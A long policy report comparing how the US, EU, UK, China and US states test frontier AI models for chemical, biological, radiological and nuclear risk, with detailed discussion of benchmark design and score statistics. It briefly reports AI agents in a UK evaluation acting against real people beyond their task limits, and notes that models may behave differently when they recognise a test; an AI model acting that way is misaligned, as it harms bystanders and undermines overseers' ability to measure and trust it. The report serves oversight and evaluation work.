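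It works in two steps. First, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Second, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The public may get the model later.

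Developers can decline all of this. Under its express terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A White House official said that officials had finished the unpublished framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The article describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so a specialised biological model that cannot hack anything would fall outside the scheme however dangerous its designs were. General-purpose models are less of a problem, since the ones that are best at hacking are usually strong in science too. Once the government has such a model, the order neither bars nor requires testing it for CBRN risks. The section on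 frontier models gives roles to the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and has them consult Commerce. It does not name the Department of Energy, despite its nuclear expertise, or the health department, so they could take part only as "other agencies, as appropriate".

The thirty-day limit gives testers enough time to run a large set of questions through a model and have experts mark the answers. It is much too short for a laboratory uplift study, because testers would first have to recruit novices and train them to work safely. Testers who want such a study will have to continue after release or use CAISSI's separate agreements. Even if they found a serious problem within the thirty days, the order would give them no power to delay the release.

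The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects to the order on other grounds. Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider with technical knowledge can catch mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government authorises cloud computing services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria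 for choosing trusted partners.

The objection is mostly right. The order does divide the design of the benchmark among three departments, but the NSA's director has the final say and the whole process is classified. An outside assessor would help. The proposed assessors would be independent of developers but less independent of the Pentagon, which funds many of them and includes the NSA. Another round of review would also take up part of a short testing period.

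The remedy would carry over to CBRN fairly easily. The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories are themselves federally funded research centres, with the necessary clearances and scientists. If officials extended the order's benchmark to chemistry and biology, they could have one laboratory design the tests and another check them.

### Private auditors instead of public testers

The White House accord of 29 September relies less on government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. They agreed to four layers of control:

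- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The external audit could be a real improvement, since outsiders see little of how companies reach their conclusions on CBRN. But the auditor reports to the board, and the accord gives government testers no right to see the model or the audit, so a foreign government would learn only what the company chose to pass on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies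 should police themselves.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has the broadest published legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of knowing that it will, so officials may learn of a model while it is still in training. The duties apply to any company that places such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models.

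The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, covers these duties in more detail. Companies do not have to sign it, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that deals with CBRN.

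Under that chapter, every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to consider CBRN risk, whether or not the company thinks its model is dangerous. The definition covers all four types of weapon, and accidents as well as attacks. It applies whether a model lowers the barriers for an attacker or increases the harm an attack could do. The definition is therefore wider than the wording ministers agreed in Seoul.

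Before release, the company has to work out how the model might be misused, test it, and decide by criteria set beforehand whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal for nuclear risk. The company then sends a report on its tests and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not have to wait for approval.

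After release, the company keeps monitoring how people use the model and gives some outside researchers access to study it. It must update its report when the risk changes materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as ten days if the model may have contributed to a death.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an online interface or the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is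 higher, including for refusing access. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers are four months old, and a right of access doesn't provide the AI Office with people who know how chemists or weapons engineers think. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including one contract on CBRN risk. The powers also apply only to general-purpose models, so most specialised biological tools fall outside them. The EU has no nuclear weapons programme of its own, and the Commission has no right to see secret information from France's.

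Even so, if an American developer refused to let anyone test a model for biological risk, CAISI would have to accept the refusal, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, could insist on access and fine the company if it didn't get it.

### Britain gets access by being useful

UK AISI has no statutory powers. Its access to unreleased models dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and chemical and biological misuse was among its main subjects. The Labour party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in 2024, but Parliament has not passed a law that requires any developer to give UK AISI access.

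Britain nevertheless does a large share of the world's government testing, which is a point in favour of the voluntary route. Companies gain from it because UK AISI can draw on knowledge in the British security services, and its specialists find weaknesses that companies can correct before anyone exploits them. Testers may also see more when a developer cooperates than a regulator would through a formal demand, because a company that expects a fine has good reason to answer only the question it was asked.

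Voluntary access is least reliable when testing matters most. A developer in a close commercial race may offer a few days of access instead of several weeks, or none. A new developer may never have agreed to provide access. UK AISI could complain publicly, but it might then lose access to the next model too. Voluntary testing would be more reliable if companies knew that the government could legally require it.

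### American state laws and the bills in Congress

In the United States, the only binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger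 to life.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state has the right to run its own tests on a model. Officials can punish a company for failing to publish its assessment or for making false statements about it, but they would have trouble judging whether the assessment was any good.

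Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main proposals from members of Congress who want the federal government to do more. The broadest, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let Homeland Security order shutdowns.

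The most relevant bill for CBRN testing is from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Department of Energy, which already employs nuclear weapons scientists, run a programme to test advanced AI. As introduced in 2025, the bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, and fine those who did at least $1 million a day. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

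A separate group of senators discussed a bill that would go further. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary could also have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Trump and the company executives signed their voluntary accord that day.

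None of these bills has become law. If Congress passed one that overrode state laws without creating federal testing, the United States would have fewer binding rules on CBRN risk than it has now.

### China tests before launch, mostly for other things

Chinese regulators examine models before launch. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, put their own questions to the model before they complete the registration. A company cannot lawfully offer the service without completing this process, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

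The published standard for these assessments deals mainly with what a chatbot might say to the public. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or socialist values, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Some of the categories could cover instructions for making a weapon, but checking for forbidden answers doesn't measure uplift. A model could refuse every question about weapons in the test and still be very capable of helping someone who got past its safeguards.

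A Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Both versions warn that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the legal check applies to the domestic service and may not reach an open-weight release aimed at foreign users. Chinese security agencies may well run classified CBRN tests, as American ones do, but there is no public account of them.

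### Why some tests need a cleared national body

The need for legal authority is clearest for nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never worked for the government. A company without staff who hold security clearances could not lawfully write realistic test questions with correct answers, and it would struggle to judge whether its model's answers were dangerous or just sounded plausible.

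Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, shows one way round this problem. From 2024 the agency's specialists tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks in a secure setting. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and the company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was now running on real conversations.

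The accuracy figure comes from tests on artificial conversations, which are probably tidier than what real users write. Attackers are also extremely rare. Suppose that one in a million conversations about nuclear subjects is truly dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags even 1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case, so people would still have to review what it flags. Anthropic unavoidably published much less about what the NNSA learned of the models' abilities than about the classifier, so outsiders cannot use the result to judge how dangerous the models were.

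The partnership shows that a secret test can produce something a company without clearances can use. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list and kept the weapons information, which Anthropic never needed to see. The same arrangement could work for the parts of chemistry and biology that governments classify.

It also limits who can take part. Only a few governments have their own nuclear weapons specialists, so a country without them could legally compel a developer to hand over a model and still be unable to test it properly. The AI Office is close to that position on nuclear risk. The United States has the specialists but no law that obliges a developer to give them access.

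The table shows the position in December 2026. It omits open-weight models, which any of these governments can download and test after release.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Timing of access | CBRN coverage | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release, as agreed | Names biological and chemical risks | No legal penalty |
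| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None named; the benchmark covers cyber capability | No legal penalty |
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply | Company reports by release; the Commission can demand access to the model | All four, under the Code | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible restriction or recall |
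| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release, as agreed | Public work mainly on chemical and biological risks | No legal penalty |
| California | State law, in force since January 2026 | No right to test; company publishes its own assessment | All four | No access to refuse; up to $1 million per violation of the reporting duties |
| New York | State law, in force from January 2027 | No right to test; company publishes its safety framework | All four | No access to refuse; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
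| China | Binding rules on public AI services | Before a public service launches | Mentioned in guidance; published tests mainly concern content | No lawful launch, or suspension of the service |

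## Run tests whose results can be compared

Two governments can test the same model and come to different conclusions without either making a mistake. One might put multiple-choice questions to a version with few safeguards, while the other watches volunteers use the public version in a laboratory. To compare the results, officials need to know what kind of test each of the governments used and how they ran it.

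### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions, usually called a benchmark. Testers put the questions to the model and mark its answers against a key, or a marking scheme if the answers are long. A second AI model often does the marking. The test is quick enough to run in the short periods of access that developers offer, and anyone who has the questions can repeat it. A high score shows that the model knows the material, but not that a user would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or act successfully on a right one.

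Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that every leading model gets nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many of the biology tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to bear on real risks. An institute that reports a single average over easy and hard questions could therefore miss most of the change.

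Specialists can also judge a model by questioning it at length or marking its work. They are the most likely to notice when a fluent answer would fail in practice or contains information missing from the open literature. But there aren't many of them, they disagree with one another, and another country can't easily check their verdict. They also know what to ask, so they may get more out of a model than a novice could.

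Most company thresholds concern uplift, so studies of people using a model come closest to what officials want to know. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers also name the obstacle that the model removes or weakens for an attacker, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

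Two studies in biology show how much results depend on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks on a computer and found that those with access to AI models did better than those with only the internet. According to Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses and took part in the study, this advantage often grew as the novices spent longer on a task. This did not happen when the researchers supplied a key reference paper, probably because the AI then had less to add.

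In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI or only the internet, and gave them a series of tasks that together resembled a longer piece of work in virology. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the whole series.

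It is easy to read too much into this result. So few people finished that the trial would have reliably detected an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the internet group's rate. It could easily have missed a doubling. The models tested are also well over a year old. Still, the contrast with the computer tasks supports the sceptics' view that people can know what to do and still be far from able to do it.

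Scale AI also found that the best model alone often outperformed novices using models. So a benchmark score can overstate what an untrained person will achieve with the same model, because people ask poor questions or ignore good answers. That gap may not be permanent, since a model that does more of the work leaves less for the user to get wrong.

Safeguard tests measure whether a protected model will give dangerous help when someone tries to get it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes measuring what a model can do from measuring whether its response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The company acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A good result may hold only until somebody finds a new way past the safeguards. Testers also have to include harmless requests, because a model that refused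 every chemistry question would otherwise get a perfect score. In the computer study, nearly 90% of participants reported that safeguards caused them no meaningful difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work.

Safeguards are often part of the product rather than the model inside it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that a product may add filters, reference material, memory and tools, any of which can change the result. Some products are agents, which plan and carry out several steps with little supervision, so testers have to check those steps as well as the final answer. The institute lists comparing results across such systems as an unsolved problem. If one government tests a bare model and another tests a chatbot built on it, their findings may differ even if both governments tested competently.

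### What the Network agreed in July 2026

*Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, is the closest thing to a common method. The Network brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including UK AISI and CAISSI. Its guidance is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and covers automated evaluations that use existing questions.

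Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one at helping chemistry graduates solve ordinary laboratory problems. Under the guidance, its staff first write down why they are running the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's institute, which says evaluators should work out what decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. If no score would change what the staff do next, they could use their limited time with the model for another test.

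The staff then define what they are measuring, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Finding the fault in a routine procedure from a written description" is a better definition than "chemistry ability", which is too vague, and it makes clear that the test does not cover buying equipment or working safely with it. If the task combines several skills, such as reading data and recalling facts, the staff should measure them separately so that a weakness in one doesn't hide a strength in another.

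Next they check validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures what its designers intended. Choosing the right fault from four options is easier than finding it unprompted, so a multiple-choice test might overstate this ability. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test. The Network recommends looking at individual questions where possible, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and comparing the model with people when that would help readers interpret the score. It also warns that evaluators who want to automate marking can drift towards testing what a machine can score instead of what they care about. This is a serious danger in CBRN work, because a model's recall of facts is much easier to mark than its usefulness to a struggling novice.

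The staff also have to set a protocol for choosing questions, putting them to the model and scoring the answers. The Network wants the scoring to be the same for every model but is more flexible about the wording of the questions, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Identical wording is therefore not always fairest, particularly when testers want to know the most a model can do. If they adjust the wording, they should do so on one group of questions and report the score on another, or they may fit the wording to the questions being scored.

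Small choices in scoring can affect results more than differences between models do. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, an institute that averages its attempts will report 50%. Another that allows four attempts and counts a question as solved if any succeeds will report about 94%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes what a user can expect from a single try, while the second is useful only if the user can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

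Evaluators should record every change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep the full logs, with the exact model version, the company serving it, the version of the test code, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because a model with the same name can have different capabilities depending on who serves it. The Network's glossary also recommends agreeing on the plan in advance, much as Gupta and colleagues did when they set their cut-offs before collecting data.

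Testers should read some of the model's answers instead of relying on the average score. A low score might come from refusals or badly formatted answers, and a high one from a model that found the answers online. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this, but accepts that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. There is no settled way to measure that yet.

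Much of this advice comes from *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. The draft is also voluntary, and it has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as "only beginning to emerge". The Network adds more advice for outside evaluators. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so developers that have signed the code have a firmer reason to pay attention to this advice.

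The guidance is sound, but its scope is narrow for CBRN purposes. It leaves out:

- human uplift studies
- expert assessment of specialised abilities
- safeguard testing
- tests of agents
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- open-world evaluations, a newer type of test that the Network calls an emerging field

It also excludes building new tests and interpreting the results. Two institutes could follow every step, agree that a model scored 70%, and still disagree about whether that was dangerous.

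Judgements about CBRN risk depend heavily on the excluded methods. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by the help a model gives people. The Amazon study relied on human participants and expert markers, and the American nuclear agency had its own specialists examine Claude. Officials can use automated benchmarks to decide which models need this kind of testing, but not to replace it.

The Network's choice is reasonable because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and ten members can agree on those more easily than on how to recruit novices or grade plans for an attack. The guidance refers readers to RAND's advice on uplift studies, among other work. UK AISI says the Network intends to concentrate next on agents, which would help with testing systems that operate scientific tools. The United States has moved first on uplift. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for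 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft. "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

### DualChem, a chemistry test made with the American government

A recent benchmark, DualChem, shows what a government can learn from a question set and what the method's limits are. Scale AI released it on 28 October 2026 under a research agreement with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its specialists advised on the scope and question categories.

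DualChem consists of 600 questions that could serve either honest research or a harmful purpose, unlike tests that openly ask for something forbidden. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best reaching about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the best models' lead over the average is real, but the order of two models a point or two apart may not be.

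In DualChem, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it. That 16-point gain is larger than the 10% of the scale that Gupta and colleagues require, but their novices had no degree in the field. DualChem's participants are closer to the science graduate in Anthropic's CB-1. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to find out how much uplift "a novice" can get, an example of how loosely evaluators still use the word. The participants also worked only on paper.

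The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway. This isn't necessarily a fault, because every question in the set had a legitimate use, and a university lecturer who noticed the same ambiguity would usually answer a student. More troublingly, refusals hardly depended on the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". The models' ratings of severity also agreed only weakly with those of experts. If these results hold more widely, a safeguard that relies on a model's own assessment of danger would be unreliable.

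Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this means another government can't repeat the test without help from Scale or CAISSI. Scale also hopes to build similar tests for other agencies, which gives it a commercial interest in the benchmark's success. A second institute with access to the questions could check the marking and the odd finding about refusals.

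### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Uplift studies use harmless substitutes for weapons work, called benign proxy tasks, such as those in the virology trial. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be the most direct test, but it would teach them the skills the study was meant to keep rare, even if national security law and the weapons treaties allowed it.

Because some of the relevant information is classified, testers also need questions they can safely show to the company, unless they can work in a secure setting, as the American nuclear agency did with Claude.

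Even a written test about weapons can be an information hazard, because evaluators need correct answers to mark it, and a good answer key would help an attacker. The country's AI safety institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's industry department) that some CBRN datasets can't be released safely for this reason. A test built from harmless chemistry or biology avoids much of the problem.

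A proxy study, which replaces the dangerous task with a harmless one, may misjudge the real danger. Participants can usually buy the materials legally, work in a proper laboratory and ask for help if something spills. An attacker may have none of these advantages, so the study could overstate the danger. It could also do so if the developer has removed hazardous material from the model's training data, because the model would then know less about the real task than about the harmless one. The study could understate the danger if volunteers give up after a few weeks when a determined group would continue for years. Harmless requests are also less likely to trigger a model's safeguards, so a proxy study may show little about how well they work.

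These errors go in different directions, and nobody can work out their combined effect from the proxy alone. When a benchmark tests something only related to the ability of interest, the Network advises evaluators to support the connection with subject expertise and threat models (accounts of how an attack might happen). Governments with weapons specialists are best placed to do this. They could check privately whether success at a harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, then tell allies how far to trust the harmless task as a proxy.

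Testers in different countries can share proxies, which is a large advantage for international work. An institute in Kenya or Singapore could run the same harmless laboratory study as one in Britain without receiving any classified documents. If each country invents its own proxy, a difference in results might come from the model, the participants or the task, and testers would have no way to tell which.

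Testing facilities also need protection from the models they test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident, which it reported in August 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people beyond the limits of their task. AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most testing by 1 October. CBRN testers should take similar precautions, because a laboratory that holds sensitive questions and models with reduced safeguards could become a source of harm. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organisations that test cyber capabilities not to rely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

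### When two institutes report different scores

Two scores can differ by chance even when testers run the tests properly. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of the similar ones evaluators might have asked, and another hundred would probably have given a different score. The 95% confidence interval, the usual way of expressing this uncertainty, runs from about 74% to 89%.

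A second model scores 87, which looks better. Its interval runs from about 79% to 92%, so the two overlap for most of their length. To judge the gap itself, a statistician would calculate its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance produces. If each model answered its own sample of 100 questions, this is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The observed gap is only 4. Two equally good models, each with a true score of 85%, would differ by at least 4 points nearly half the time.

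A larger test can settle the matter. Suppose that the true scores really are 83% and 87%, and that evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions each model needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.04² ≈ 1,250

The number of questions needed rises steeply as the gap between models' scores shrinks. Around the same scores, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 200 questions per model, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 5,000. Even DualChem, a substantial benchmark, has only 600 expert-written questions, and few institutes could write thousands of good CBRN questions on their own.

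Suppose two institutes test the same model with separate sets of 100 questions, and their governments have agreed to act at 85%. One institute reports 83% and the other 87%. Neither can tell from its score which side of the threshold the model is on, but a minister who sees only the scores might conclude that the model is safe in one country and dangerous in the other. If the questions are similar enough to combine, the model answered 170 of 200 correctly, or 85%, with an interval from about 79% to 89%, so the institutes still can't tell which side it is on.

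Governments can decide beforehand what to do when a result is inconclusive. Under a cautious rule like OpenAI's, they would treat the threshold as crossed unless the test could rule it out. To be cleared, a model would have to score about 77% or lower on a 100-question test, but could score up to about 83% on a 1,250-question test. Developers who dislike cautious rules therefore have a good reason to support larger tests.

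Comparing two models takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones. Neither can then score higher by getting an easier set, and the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up a tenth of the questions, evaluators need roughly 480 questions to detect a 4-point gap, instead of 1,250 per model when each answers different questions. If two institutes put the same questions to the same model and get very different scores, the settings, the marking or the version of the model they received probably differed.

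Asking each question several times helps because AI models don't always give the same answer, but asking 100 questions ten times is less informative than asking 1,000 different questions once. *NIST AI 800-3*, published in February 2026, recommends statistical models that can account for variation both between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier models on three general benchmarks, and in many cases they measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

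Adding questions to a test does not correct a consistent difference in marking. If one institute's automated marker gives scores 4 points higher than the other's for the same answers, a test with 1,250 questions will only make both institutes more confident in a gap that comes from the marking rather than the model. They could find the cause by having people mark a sample of each other's transcripts, if their governments let them exchange the transcripts.

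## Keeping the evaluation going after release

Even a carefully graded test covers only one version of a model. After release, developers train the model further, let it use more computing power on each answer, and connect it to search engines, databases and laboratory software. Their customers build it into products that no tester has seen. If a government tested only before release, its results would soon apply to a version that few people still use.

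### Why a result goes out of date

New tools can change the risk without any change to the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, points out in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a general-purpose model operating specialised biological tools can make the combination more dangerous just by reducing the expertise a user needs, even if it doesn't advance biology.

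The specialised tools also improve independently of the general-purpose models that use them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives the example of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A general-purpose model that operated the 2022 tools harmlessly might pose a different risk with the 2025 ones, even if its developer had not changed it.

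Test questions can leak, too. If someone posts them online, a later model may learn the answers in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such questions without having seen them, but 20 of the 100 on a test have leaked. It answers those 20 from memory and gets 48 of the other 80 right, for a score of 68. Testers comparing it with a model trained before the leak would overestimate the improvement by 8 points.

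Testers can even evaluate the wrong model by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. A foreign institute testing Moonshot's online service at the time might have recorded Claude's results as those of Moonshot's model.

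Anthropic's conclusions show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. The company considers that its 2025 tests clearly showed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards were therefore mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about what its current models can do, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of dual-use biology.

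### An American plan to keep watching

In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about open-weight models. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took on the question and received 332 public comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that officials keep monitoring the evidence and be ready to act.

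NTIA proposed a cycle of three steps. Officials would first collect evidence through research, audits and disclosures, which they could make compulsory if necessary, and maintain risk indicators and thresholds. They would then evaluate the evidence against agreed benchmarks and definitions, which would require the government to keep its own specialists. If the risk had grown, they would restrict access to models or take other measures.

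NTIA wanted officials to measure, among other things, the lag between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one, which it expected to be months or years. Suppose the lag is eight months, and testers find in January that a closed model has crossed a threshold. Officials then have until about September to tighten the screening of DNA orders or persuade developers to hold something back. Without this early warning, the cycle would often start too late. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the models were public.

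On CBRN weapons, NTIA worried about how many people could get, adapt and share an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. It wanted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks analyzed separately, and cautioned that information may not be the highest barrier to building any of these weapons. It also judged open-weight models only by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, older technology such as search engines, and existing open models.

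In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on these tasks over information on the internet. Later studies have made that claim out of date, which is a good argument for the cycle NTIA proposed.

The plan has little detail on other countries. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government to encourage international coordination on open models while keeping the option to restrict some classes of them. But an American restriction would have little effect on a model that a company in France or China had already published, so the third step depends more on other countries' cooperation than the first two do.

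Less than six months after the report was published, President Trump revoked the order that had called for it, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Some of the monitoring has continued elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where a testing centre at NIST assesses Chinese open-weight models after their release. Congress has passed no law requiring anyone to respond to a bad result.

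### Events that call for a new test

The European Union and several companies have named specific events that should lead to a new assessment. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rules in the table come from policies that both companies have since rewritten, but they are the clearest published attempts to define in numbers when a new assessment is due. They refer to "effective compute", a measure of training scale that counts better methods as well as more hardware.

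| Event | Where it appears | Who must act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change, such as further training or new tools, that undermines the earlier risk assessment | EU Code of Practice | Developer that signed the Code | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| A serious incident or near miss, or a sign that the earlier tests were misleading | EU Code of Practice | Developer that signed the Code | Within a reasonable time of learning of it |
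| Six months since the last report, for a company's most capable models | EU Code of Practice | Developer that signed the Code | Every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model has not changed |
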